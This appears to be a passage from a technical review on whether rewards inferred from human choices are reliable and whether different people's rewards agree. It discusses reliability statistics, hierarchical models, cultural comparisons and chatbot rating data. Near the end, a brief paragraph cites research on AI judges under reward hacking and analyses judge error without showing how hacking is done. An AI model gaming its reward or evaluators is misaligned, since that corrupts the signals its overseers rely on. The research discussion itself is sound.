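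The study also contains an indirect test of whether preferences inferred in 2023 still applied. Kirk and colleagues had trained one of the four models on everybody's ratings from 2023, and another on the same ratings with an adjustment for each individual. If people had distinctive preferences that lasted and the training had captured them, they should have liked the individually adjusted model better. They rated it only 1.5 points out of 100 higher, and the two models did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first. The small advantage could mean that individual preferences had changed, but it could equally mean that about 45 ratings per person were too few to learn them, or that most people want much the same thing from a chatbot.

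## Do rewards inferred from different people agree?

One cyclist hates being late, and another loves the park. Given rides from before and after the bridge, a good method should infer different rewards for them, so a close match would suggest an error. Agreement between people is evidence that a method is reliable only if the researcher has reason to think they share a reward. Without such a reason, disagreement may reflect a real difference between them.

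Researchers who study movement often expect agreement, since people have similar arms and nervous systems. Researchers who study culture often expect the opposite.

### A shared cost for human movement

Movement researchers usually infer a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) asked 20 people to close their eyes and quickly touch a tall vertical bar. Each person did this 20 times from each of five starting postures. They could touch the bar at any height, and the height they chose helped distinguish between costs that predict similar movements towards a fixed point. For each person, the researchers looked for the mixture of eight possible costs that best reproduced the average movements.

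For 15 of the 20 people, the mixture consisted mainly of mechanical energy and joint acceleration, which is low when the joints move smoothly. Across the group, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness about 35%. The weights are a poor guide to how similar people are, because the costs have different units. For the most typical person, for example, a cost that favours short paths had a sizeable weight but contributed less than 1% of the total.

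Two people appeared to place no weight on energy. Both reached erratically, and one touched the bar all over. Berret and colleagues conclude that these two were not minimising the same cost as the others. But averaging many scattered reaches may produce a path the person never took, so the averaging could also explain the zero weight on energy. The model fitted both people badly, with errors of 6.1 and 6.2 cm, compared with 4.6 cm or less for all but one of the others.

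Berret and colleagues then modeled everyone with the same mixed cost function, weighting energy and acceleration ten to one. It reproduced the paths better than any single cost function did. A common cost function is therefore a useful approximation, but the researchers note that the real weights may vary from person to person.

A more direct test is to use the costs inferred from each person to predict everyone's movements. In *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2019), a robot disturbed a hinged object, and three people each moved it back into position 15 times. The table gives the average error in the predicted joint angles. When the researchers predicted a person's movement with that person's own model, they left the movement out of the fit.

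| Movements by | Person 1's model | Person 2's model | Person 3's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.78° | 3.23° | 2.39° |
| Person 2 | 3.99° | 2.45° | 3.59° |
| Person 3 | 2.22° | 1.91° | 1.56° |

Each person's own model predicted their movements best, so the models capture something individual. Models should be compared within each row, because some people's movements are harder to predict than others'. For example, Person 2's model was more accurate for Person 3 than for Person 2. The evidence is weakest for Person 3, whose own model was only 0.35° more accurate than Person 2's, a difference of about one standard error if the two models' errors are independent.

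Comparing the weights would have suggested much greater disagreement. The weight on reaching the target, relative to effort, was around 0.01 for Person 1 and 0.000001 for Person 3. But the program fixed the start and end of each predicted movement, so very small weights may hardly affect the path. Each model also included that person's joint limits, so better predictions need not come from a better estimate of the cost function.

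*Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait* (2025) reports a similar pattern for two people who each had one weak leg. For each of the four legs, the weights fitted to that leg predicted its muscle forces best, and weights from the other person transferred reasonably well. However, if the researchers fitted and tested the weights on the same recordings, each leg's own weights were bound to predict best.

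### Does one cost fit everybody?

Two recent studies reanalyze the 2011 data and let the weights change during a movement. In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) fitted weights to one person's reaches, ten from each posture. These weights predicted that person's other reaches with an error of about 8°, and a second person's reaches about equally well. Testing on an unseen person is the right approach, but two people are too few to show how much people differ in general.

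The same group later made a much broader claim. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) argue that a single cost function that varies over the movement can reconstruct reaching by all 15 people in their dataset, in all five postures. They compared it with more specific cost functions and with the fixed weights from 2011. The errors below are averages over the five postures.

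| Weights fitted to | Cost functions | Movements per fit | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person in each posture | 75 | 3 | 9.7° |
| Each person | 15 | 5 | 12.5° |
| Everyone together | 1 | 75 | 12.5° |
| Fixed weights from 2011 | – | – | 15.7° |

The paper reports that the shared cost reduces the error by 27.65%. That figure is based on an overall error of 11.17°, which the paper also lists as the overall error for the personal costs and as the error for one posture in the most specific fit. The shared cost's errors for the five postures have a different average, which would make the reduction about 20%.

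The shared cost still performs as well as the personal ones, but this doesn't show that people's costs are equal. An error of 12.5° could hide real differences, and from the hardest posture, the shared cost was off by 18°. Mehrdad and colleagues make the same point about the older weights, arguing that many different mixtures fit equally badly when errors are large.

The comparison also favours the shared cost, which was fitted to 75 movements, while each personal cost was fitted to five. The model is very flexible, with seven weights for every two time steps, compared with eight recorded joint angles and velocities. Personal costs fitted to so few movements are likely to be noisy, and this noise could cancel any advantage from fitting the individual. The researchers also fitted the shared cost to all 15 people, so the result doesn't test whether it would work for anyone else.

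The two analyses also differ on what people minimise, although each found broad agreement between people. Berret and colleagues found a large role for energy, while the 2026 paper found that joint acceleration dominates and energy matters little.

### High agreement with low reliability

Suppose that people's true weights on some attribute have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2. People agree closely, since about 95% of them have a weight between 0.8 and 1.2. But the reliability is low:

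$$\text{ICC} = \frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 0.2$$

Two estimates for the same person differ by 0.23 on average, and estimates for two different people differ by 0.25. A researcher can be confident that people value the attribute at about 1, but she can hardly tell who values it more. Raising the ICC to 0.8 would take about 16 times as much data from each person.

The contrast is sharper for a whole reward. Suppose a reward has many such weights, and their averages vary across attributes with a standard deviation of 1. Rewards inferred from two different people would then correlate at about 0.95, and two rewards inferred from the same person would correlate at 0.96, even though the ICC of each weight would still be 0.2. The correlations are high because some attributes matter much more than others to everybody, so they contain almost no information about individuals.

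Psychologists call this the reliability paradox. In Hedge and colleagues' experiments, for example, students looked at large letters made up of small ones. They identified the large letters faster than the small ones, and the average advantage was about the same in both sessions, but its estimated ICC was 0. Differences between people make an average effect harder to detect, so experimenters favour tasks in which people respond alike, and these tasks tend to have a low ICC.

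Later work suggests that better tasks can reduce the problem. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions of standard tests that encourage people to process the conflicting information. Some of these versions gave reliable individual estimates in under 100 trials. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, based on more than 250 people, finds that a stable estimate of a trait may need more than one session. For inferred rewards, the equivalent of a better task is an environment where people with different rewards would behave differently.

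The paradox also helps to explain how a shared cost function can match personal ones. In the example, the group's average estimates a person's weight with a typical error of 0.1, while the estimate from her own data has a typical error of 0.2. The average is more accurate even though her true weight differs from it. Her own estimate becomes more accurate only once she has supplied more than four times as much data.

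### Altruism in two cultural groups

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, expected people to differ. They recruited 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States to play a cooking game where players score points by delivering onion soup. Each participant had an onion store close to the stove, while the other player, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further for onions. Participants could pass onions to the other player across a bridge, but this left them less time for their own cooking.

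In the first one-minute round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered (standard deviation 0.28), and White participants shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21). Dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation gives a Cohen's d of about 0.4, a small to moderate effect. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 62% of the time. The paper also reports a d of 0.28, but that is for the difference between the first and third rounds.

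Oliveira and colleagues then used IRL to fit one reward to each group. With the reward for having onions in one's own pot set to 1, the reward for the other player having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The Latino group's reward was more than three times as large, although that group shared less than twice as often. The researchers could test how large a gap could arise by chance by shuffling the group labels among the 300 participants many times and refitting the rewards each time.

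These rewards may not describe any individual. Participants delivered 2,958 onions and gave 476 of them, about one in six, to the other player. The same totals could come from people who all give away about one onion in six, or from a few who always give and many who never do. Fitting a reward to the pooled deliveries cannot distinguish these cases.

Culture is only one possible explanation for the gap between the Latino and White groups. Men made up 48% of the Latino group and 22% of the White group, and Oliveira and colleagues name gender as another possible influence on sharing. The gap was significant only in the first round. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, where half of them received help. Participants who received help shared far more in the third round than in the first, so a brief experience can change the behaviour from which the researchers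 infer a cultural value.

Noise in individual scores matters for such comparisons too. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, correct several papers that call low reliability harmless when comparing groups. When something other than the score defines the groups, and the score is equally reliable in both,

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{ICC}}$$

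Random error doesn't change the expected gap between two groups' averages, but it spreads out the scores, so the standardised gap shrinks. If the sharing score had an ICC of 0.5, the true d behind an observed d of 0.42 would be about 0.59, and detecting the difference would take twice as many people as with a perfect measure. Finding no difference between groups is therefore weak evidence of agreement when individual estimates are unreliable.

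### Splitting a reward into shared and personal parts

Some methods assume that people partly agree. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, write the reward of demonstrator $i$ as

$$R_i = R_0 + \alpha_i \tilde{R}_i$$

Here $R_0$ is the task reward, which everyone shares, $\tilde{R}_i$ reflects the demonstrator's personal strategy, and $\alpha_i$ sets how much weight that strategy gets. The method first infers a rough reward and policy from each person's demonstrations. It then adds increasing random noise to the policy and records how quickly the estimated return falls. Finally, it trains neural networks for the shared and personal parts together, so that their sum matches the recorded returns. One penalty shrinks the personal parts towards zero, and another pushes them apart so that they distinguish between strategies.

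For a simulated hopping robot, the shared part correlated at 0.95 with the true task reward, compared with 0.55 for Multi-Style Reward Distillation, an earlier method that also separates the two parts. But the demonstrators were artificial agents that the researchers had trained partly on the same task reward, so the result shows that the method can find a shared part when one exists, and human demonstrators may not have one.

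As in Beliaev and Pedarsani's model of expertise, behaviour alone cannot determine the split between shared and personal parts, so the result depends on the penalties. Suppose every $\alpha_i$ is 1, the totals are fixed, and the only penalty is on the squared size of the personal parts. The shared part is then the average of the totals. If three cyclists have a weight of 1 on the park and a fourth has a weight of 0, the shared weight is 0.75, even though the fourth cyclist doesn't care about the park. Adding more people like her would lower it, so the "shared" reward depends on who is in the sample.

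Differences that don't reflect different tastes can end up in the personal parts. In the earlier two-state world, the rewards (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, −8, 10, 2) differ only by shaping, so two people with these rewards would behave identically. Subtracting their average, (0, −3.5, 5, 1.5), leaves one person with a personal part of (0, 4.5, −5, −0.5) and the other with its negative, so they appear to have opposite strategies. Similarly, if two people have the same tastes but one is less consistent, her smaller estimated weights will look like a strategy of her own. Canonicalising and rescaling the rewards before splitting them would prevent both errors.

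Xue and colleagues also assume that each demonstrator follows a single strategy and that the analyst knows which demonstrations belong to that strategy. Someone who changes strategy between sessions would violate the first assumption. Most of their tests used two strategies, and one used three. Their only human demonstrations came from experimenters who used a simulated robot arm to move a kettle, either by pushing the kettle's body or by holding its handle.

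### A matrix of distances within and between people

A researcher who doesn't want to assume either agreement or disagreement can measure both in the same study. She records each person in two sessions, fits a reward to each session separately, and computes the distance between every first-session reward and every second-session reward. Here is a made-up result for three cyclists:

| | Ana, April | Bea, April | Cleo, April |
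|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, March | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Bea, March | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Cleo, March | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The diagonal shows the distances between rewards inferred from the same person, which average 0.30. The distance between Ana's and Bea's rewards is hardly larger than the distances within each of their own, so there is little evidence that their rewards differ. Cleo's rewards are about twice as far from Ana's and Bea's as from each other. The average distance between people, 0.52, would hide this pattern.

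All nine distances are between a March estimate and an April estimate, so they all include the effect of any change that affects everyone, such as new roadworks. If the distances on the diagonal are as large as the others, checking whether refits within each session agree will show whether the estimates are too noisy.

To test whether the rewards identify individuals, she can shuffle the names on the April rewards and recalculate the average of the diagonal. She should not treat the distances as independent, because each person contributes to several of them. With three people, there are only six possible arrangements, so even the best possible match would occur by chance one time in six, compared with one time in 120 with five people.

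A researcher who measures distances between rewards should also test how well the rewards predict behaviour. She fits one reward to everyone except Cleo and another to some of Cleo's rides, then compares how well each predicts the rest of Cleo's rides. If the reward fitted to the others does much worse, Cleo probably differs from them in her values, beliefs or planning. The researcher repeats the test for each person.

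If the others' reward predicts as well as Cleo's own or better, she may be like them, or her own estimate may be too noisy. The researcher can find out which by fitting her reward to more of her rides. If Cleo differs from the group, her own reward should eventually predict better. The results for each person should appear separately, since an average can hide a minority whom the shared reward predicts badly.

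## How can real differences between people be separated from estimation noise?

Fitting a separate reward to each person makes people look more different than they are, because the variance of the estimates is the true variance plus the error variance. The error variance, or sampling variance, is how much a person's estimate would vary if she made a fresh set of choices with the same weights. Suppose people's true weights on some attribute have a variance of 0.04 and the sampling variance is 0.16. The estimates then have a variance of 0.20, five times the true variance, and a reliability of 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. Collecting four times as many choices from each person would cut the sampling variance to 0.04 and raise the reliability to 0.5, but the variance of the estimates would still be twice the true variance.

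An analyst who knows the sampling variance can subtract it from the observed variance of the estimates. Another method is to fit rewards separately to two random halves of each person's choices. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the covariance between the two sets of estimates estimates the true variance between people. Both methods are imprecise in small studies. With 100 people, an observed variance of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.03, so subtracting a sampling variance of 0.16 gives 0.04 with the same standard error. The result can even be negative, which is impossible for a true variance.

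### A model with several levels

A hierarchical model estimates the true variance and everyone's weights together. It describes how a person's choices arise, step by step:

1. Each person $i$ has a lasting weight $\theta_i$, drawn from a population distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. Analysts usually assume that this distribution is normal.
2. In session $t$ her weight is $\theta_{it} = \theta_i + \eta_t + \gamma_{it}$. The shift $\eta_t$ affects everyone, as practice might, while $\gamma_{it}$ affects only her, as her mood might.
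3. Her weights for that session give each option a value.
4. She chooses among the options by the softmax rule.

A program then searches for the population distribution, the session shifts and the personal weights that best explain all the choices.

Katahira, Oba and Toyama (2024), in *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?*, use the same division to explain what a retest correlation measures. If estimates from the two sessions are equally accurate, then

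$$\text{retest correlation} = \rho_{\text{true}} \times \rho_{\text{est}}^2$$

where $\rho_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between people's true weights in the two sessions, and $\rho_{\text{est}}$ is the correlation between true and estimated weights within a session. In one of their examples, the retest correlation is 0.30 and $\rho_{\text{true}}$ is 0.74. Estimation error must then account for a factor of 0.30 / 0.74 = 0.41, so it does more damage than real change between sessions. More choices per session would help here. If real change were the main problem, the researcher would need more sessions instead.

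### Shrinkage towards the group mean

Suppose that Cleo's own rides give an estimate $x$ with sampling variance $s^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her true weight is $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2s^2}\right) \times \exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

The first factor is larger when $\theta$ explains her rides well, and the second is larger when $\theta$ is common in the population. Their product is greatest where $(x-\theta)/s^2 = (\theta-\mu)/\tau^2$, which gives

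$$\hat\theta = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(x-\mu)$$

The reliability is the fraction of the distance between the group mean and a person's own estimate that remains after shrinkage. If the group mean is 0.5 and Cleo's own estimate is 1.0, a reliability of 0.2 shrinks her estimate to 0.6. With four times as many rides, the reliability rises to 0.5 and her estimate shrinks only to 0.75.

Shrinking estimates toward the group mean makes them more accurate on average. If the variance between people is 0.04 and the noise variance is 0.16, the average squared error is 0.16 for the separate estimates and 0.032 for the shrunken ones. But giving everyone the group mean would reduce the error to 0.04, so the personal data add little.

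Shrunken estimates are also a poor measure of how much people differ. Their variance in this example is 0.008, a fifth of the true variance, while the variance of the separate estimates is five times the true variance. Analysts should instead report the model's estimate of $\tau^2$, after checking that it is not close to zero merely because the data are scarce. If it is, the model will pull everyone's estimate to the mean and make people look identical.

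### Why one choice per person is not enough

In the earlier mixed group, half the people have a weight of 4 on an attribute and half have a weight of 0. When two options differ by one unit of the attribute, 74% of choices go to the option with more of it, the same share as in a group where everyone has a weight of 1.05. If each person answers once, the analyst can't tell these groups apart.

Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the uniform group from the mixed group. People in the uniform group repeat their choice 62% of the time. In the mixed group, people with a weight of 4 nearly always repeat theirs and the others do so half the time, for an average of 73%.

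Asking each person a different question can also help, but only if the analyst trusts the softmax rule. If the options differ by two units, the rule predicts 89% for the uniform group and 75% for the mixed one. But a result of 75% could also come from a uniform group that doesn't follow the rule.

AI companies often train models on comparisons from many people who each supply only a few. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes a dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and cites a proof that one comparison per user isn't enough to determine the population's average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who gave which answer, no estimator in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably estimate the variance in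 people's rewards, however large the dataset. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that anonymous comparisons show which option people favour overall, but not what their disagreement means.

### Fitting two sessions together

To study stability, the analyst can model each person's true weights in the two sessions as a pair drawn from a joint normal distribution whose parameters include the correlation between sessions. *Test-retest reliability of the play-or-pass version of the Iowa Gambling Task* fits a model of this kind. The correlation parameter estimates $\rho_{\text{true}}$, the stability of the weights themselves, with estimation noise removed.

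Correlating the individual estimates gives a different answer. Suppose that $\rho_{\text{true}}$ is 0.5 and the variances in each session are again 0.04 and 0.16. With many people and a correct model, the analyst should expect these results:

| Method | Correlation between sessions |
|---|---|
| Fit each session separately and correlate the estimates | 0.10 |
| Fit both sessions jointly and correlate the shrunken estimates | 0.76 |
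| Fit both sessions jointly and use the model's correlation parameter | 0.50 |

In the first row, noise reduces the correlation to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Shrinking the separate estimates doesn't change this correlation, because it multiplies everyone's distance from the mean by the same number. In the second row, the joint fit uses each month's choices to improve the estimate for the other month. Any error in the April data therefore moves both the March and April estimates in the same direction, so they agree more closely than the true weights do.

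*Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* compared three ways of estimating retest reliability in 500 simulated datasets, each with 38 people who made 160 choices in each of two sessions. Separate fits substantially understated the true reliability, and estimates from joint fits moderately overstated it. Reliability calculated from the joint model's own variances showed no obvious bias. In the paper's real data, the three methods gave intraclass correlations of 0.42, 0.66 and 0.53, respectively, for how often people chose correctly.

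Shrinkage can raise the correlation even with separate fits if some people's estimates are noisier than others'. In an example from Katahira and colleagues, true values have a standard deviation of 1 and don't change between sessions. The standard error is 2 for careless people and 0.5 for careful ones, which gives reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. With equal numbers of each, the raw estimates from two sessions correlate at 0.32 and the shrunken ones at 0.68. The careless people's estimates are as uninformative as before, but shrinkage has moved them close to the mean, where they hardly affect the correlation. The higher figure is misleading if the careless people are the patients a study is about.

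This may partly explain why Schaaf and colleagues' hierarchical estimates looked more stable than their separate ones. In the game with two pictures, the ICC for scale was 0.08 with separate maximum-likelihood fits and 0.42 with hierarchical fits. Fitting both sessions jointly did not consistently improve agreement further. Estimates in the two-picture game agreed no better than before, and in the game with changing shapes, the correlation for the learning rate from losses rose only from 0.28 to 0.37.

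Some researchers report the model's correlation parameter as the reliability of their measure. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* found much higher reliability with joint models than with separate fits. But Katahira and colleagues point out that the parameter excludes estimation error, so it can be high even when no individual estimate is dependable.

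*Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser, 2023) applied the joint method to 57 people who played a game twice. In the game, the more rewarding option sometimes triggered a scream. Most measures from the game had reliabilities between 0.4 and 0.77. In simulations, estimates of the model's parameters correlated with the true values at 0.77 to 0.86. A correlation of 0.7 between people's true sensitivities would therefore shrink to about 0.4 to 0.5 between their estimated sensitivities.

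The rate at which players learned from screams had a correlation of −0.45 between sessions. If taken at face value, this means that faster learners in one session tended to be slower in the next. Yamamori and colleagues suggest that practice, a different volume setting or the small number of screams may be responsible.

### What 1,396 people reward in AI responses

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows how people can really differ even when the estimates for individuals are almost useless. The researchers analysed the 2023 ratings from the study whose participants Kirk and colleagues later resurveyed. The 1,396 people had a median of six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four language models answered the same prompt, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers measured twelve features of the 29,347 answers,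 including length, lists and refusals, and estimated how ratings varied with each feature among answers to the same prompt.

Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.56 more points, or 0.23 of the typical spread in a person's ratings. In the hierarchical model, each person has a lasting weight on length, and their weight in any one conversation can differ from it. The lasting weights had a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If they are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. A person's weight varied by the same amount between conversations, so a single conversation is weak evidence of that person's lasting weight.

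Five of the twelve features showed statistically significant lasting differences after correction for multiple tests. The test statistic for length was 103, compared with a maximum of 5.7 across 100 simulated datasets without lasting differences.

They then split each person's conversations into random halves and estimated her weights from each half separately. Across the twelve features, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.021 on average. Simulations of the same procedure show what to expect for length:

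| Data | Correlation between halves for length |
|---|---|
| Simulated, no lasting differences | 0.001 |
| Simulated, differences as large as estimated | 0.044 |
| Simulated, differences twice as large | 0.133 |
| Real participants | 0.018 |

With about 1,400 people, a correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so the real figure is compatible with either of the first two rows. A near-zero correlation is therefore not evidence for or against people valuing length equally. If the second row is right, weights estimated from all of a person's conversations have a reliability of about 0.08. Raising it to 0.5 would take about 65 conversations per person instead of six.

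The evidence for lasting differences comes mainly from the hierarchical model, which may overstate them. A simpler estimate of the true variance for length, based on the covariance between halves, is 5.9 squared rating points (95% interval −10.2 to 19.9). The hierarchical model's estimate on the same scale is 19.3, near the top of that interval.

Participants' written comments provide some separate evidence that differences in the weight people give to length last, at least partly. People who had asked for shorter rather than longer answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

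Personal weights did not help predict which answers people would prefer. Pooled weights put 65.8% of pairs from new conversations in the right order, and adding personal weights lowered this by 0.02 percentage points. The most useful personal information, which included those written comments, added 0.13 points, while a more flexible model of the average person added 1.11 points.

People's stated reasons for their choices were much more reproducible. After each conversation, participants rated how much seven attributes, such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. These ratings correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 between random halves of a person's conversations, partly because some people give high ratings to everything. The relative importance of the attributes to each person correlated at 0.29 to 0.54.

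But the reported reasons were only weakly associated with the measured features, with standardised associations of 0.03 for the feature meant to match the attribute and 0.045 for length. The association with the person's own rating of how well the answer did on that attribute was 0.55. If someone always says that accuracy mattered, her reasons are stable, but we can't tell from them whether she will prefer the longer answer.

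The features were often poor measures of the attributes, so this doesn't prove that people misunderstand their own choices. For example, the researchers measured factual content by the density of numbers and capitalised words, which was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer. The same problem affected the priorities that participants stated before their conversations. Those who prioritised an attribute did not, on average, give more weight to the matching feature, but they did give higher ratings to models that other people considered strong on that attribute.

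### Continuous differences or distinct types

In economics, the standard hierarchical model is the mixed logit. The probability of one person's choices $j_1, \dots, j_T$ is

$$P(j_1,\dots,j_T) = \int \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(j_t \mid w)\Big] f(w)\, dw$$

where $f(w)$ is the population distribution of the weights. The product is inside the integral because the same weights apply to all of her choices. *Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit* (2018) describes this as the usual specification. The integral generally has no exact formula, so programs average over random draws of $w$.

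*Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (2019) describes an extension in which the same person's weights can also vary from one choice to the next. If an analyst omits this variation and pools two sessions, the estimates will mostly reflect lasting differences between people, as may have happened in the wind-farm survey.

A latent class model replaces the continuous distribution with a few types of people, as *An Early Stopping Bayesian Data Assimilation Approach for Mixed-Logit Estimation* (2021) explains. The integral over that distribution becomes a sum over types, each with its own weights and share of the population. Suppose that half of all cyclists take the park on 90% of mornings and the other half on 50%. A cyclist takes the park three times in a row with probability 0.73 if she is the first type and 0.125 if she is the second. If she does so, the probability that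 she is the first type is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.125), or 85%. Treating her as certainly the first type would ignore the 15% chance that she is the second.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, built a hierarchical IRL model in which each demonstrator has her own reward and scale. The model estimates how both vary across demonstrators. The rewards over all states must sum to 1, which separates them from the scale.

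One test of a hierarchical model used simulated demonstrators in random environments, with a single 50-step demonstration for each reward. As more demonstrators with different rewards were added, a method that assumed one shared reward slowly got worse, while the hierarchical method improved because it learned more about the population. But the simulation generated rewards in the way the model assumes, so the test doesn't show how well the model would describe real people.

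Other IRL methods sort demonstrations into clusters, each with its own reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes methods that need the number of clusters in advance from those that use a Dirichlet process, which does not fix the number. After $n$ trajectories, the prior probability that the next one starts a new cluster is $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, where the analyst chooses $\alpha$. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses this prior for reward weights that may differ from one trajectory to the next. Such a method can put one person's trajectories into different clusters, so a researcher can test stability by checking how often that person's trajectories from different sessions fall into the same cluster.

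### When the assumptions fail

The assumed shape of the population affects both the estimated differences and the shrinkage. If half the people have a weight of 4 on an attribute and the other half have a weight of 0, a normal distribution with the same mean (2) and standard deviation (2) implies that 16% of people dislike the attribute, although nobody does. Shrinkage under this distribution pulls everyone's estimate towards 2, a weight that nobody has.

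*Nonparametric mixed logit model with market-level parameters estimated from market share data* (2023) warns that the usual distributions can be a problem when real tastes don't follow them. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) proposes flexible mixtures as an alternative. An analyst can check the shape of the distribution by simulating choices from the fitted model and comparing them with real choices. With the normal distribution above, about 7% of simulated people would choose the option with more of the attribute in at most two of ten questions, compared with only about 3% of real people.

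Hierarchical models also assume that a person's choices are independent once her weights are known. Suppose that respondents answer in blocks of four, thinking about only the first question and repeating that answer for the other three. Their data then contain only a quarter as much information as the model assumes. If the actual sampling variance is 0.16, the model will estimate it as 0.04. If the estimated weights have a variance of 0.20, the analyst will conclude that the variance between people is 0.16 and the reliability is 0.8, when the correct values are 0.04 and 0.2.

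Modelling the blocks explicitly helps prevent this error. Chen and colleagues did this by letting weights vary between conversations. Another check is to assign whole blocks to people at random and refit the model. If large, lasting differences between people still appear, they can't be real.

A latent class model with too few classes will assign someone like Cleo, whose values are unusual, to the nearest common type, while one with too many will mistake noise for additional types. If tastes vary continuously, the number of classes has no real meaning, and a larger dataset will usually support more of them because each one covers a smaller part of the range. The analyst can compare how well models with different numbers of classes predict the choices of people left out of the fit. She can also fit the model separately to random halves of each person's choices and check whether it groups the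 same people together both times. To see how many classes her procedure finds when tastes are continuous, she can run it on a simulated population.

Retesting may not distinguish a personal difference from an effect of context. Suppose everyone gives length a weight of 0.1 for simple questions and 0.4 for complicated ones. Someone who asks simple questions 90% of the time will appear to have a weight of 0.13, and someone who asks complicated ones 90% of the time will appear to have one of 0.37. If they keep these habits, the difference will recur in every session, even though both people would rate the same answers to the same question alike.

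Chen and colleagues found that length mattered more for longer prompts and for controversial topics. When they allowed for both, the standard deviation of lasting weights on length stayed at about 0.17, so these two influences don't explain the differences between people, though others they didn't measure still could.

Context can also change partway through a demonstration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) models a demonstrator as switching between several rewards along one trajectory, and estimates both the rewards and the probabilities of switching. This method outperformed one that assigned each whole trajectory to a single reward. A cyclist might care about speed on the way to work and scenery on the way home. If Ana records mostly morning rides and Bea mostly evening ones, fitting a single reward to each would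 make them look like different types, while comparing only their morning rides might show no difference.

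## Can inferred rewards agree because they share an estimator's assumptions?

Studies of stability usually apply one estimator to every person and session. If that estimator is based on a wrong assumption about how people choose, it can produce the same error each time. The inferred rewards then agree even though they are all wrong, and collecting more choices makes them agree more closely without correcting the error.

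### A bias that cancels out

Suppose that a method adds the same bias to everyone's estimate. The estimate of person $i$'s weight in session $t$ is then

$$x_{it} = \theta_i + b + e_{it}$$

where $\theta_i$ is her true weight, $b$ is the bias and $e_{it}$ is the error in that estimate alone. Subtracting one of her estimates from the other leaves $e_{i1} - e_{i2}$, because the bias cancels. It also cancels when a researcher compares two people, and it has no effect on the variance of the estimates or on the ICC. If everyone's true weight is 1, the bias is 2 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimates will cluster tightly around 3.

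A shared bias can even raise the correlation between whole rewards. Suppose a reward has many weights, with a variance of 1 across attributes, and different people's weights are unrelated. Each estimate has an error variance of 0.5. The table shows the expected correlations without a bias and with a bias that is the same for everyone but has a variance of 1 across attributes.

| Correlation between | No bias | Shared bias |
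|---|---|---|
| Two estimates for the same person | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Estimates for two different people | 0 | 0.40 |
| An estimate and the person's true reward | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The bias makes the method look more reliable and makes people look more alike, while the estimates become less accurate.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the same problem for AI judges, language models that score other models' answers. They split each judge's error into a part common to all the judges and a part specific to that judge, and prove that the common part cannot be identified from the scores alone, because adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Similarly, estimates that cluster around 3 could come from true weights of 1 and a bias of 2, or from true weights of 3 and no bias.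 Deciding between these requires outside information or a further assumption.

### The snack and the meal

Suppose everyone in a study can either take a snack now or wait two steps for a meal. The snack is worth 1 to them, the meal is worth 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9² × 3 = 2.43, so someone who planned fully would wait. But these people look only one step ahead, where waiting brings them nothing, so they all take the snack.

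An estimator that assumes full planning will infer from each of these choices that the meal, after discounting, is worth less than the snack. If $M$ is the meal's value, then $0.81M < 1$, so $M$ is less than about 1.23. The estimator gives this same wrong answer for every person and every session, so its results agree perfectly. It would give the same answer for someone who valued the meal at 10, so it hides real differences between people.

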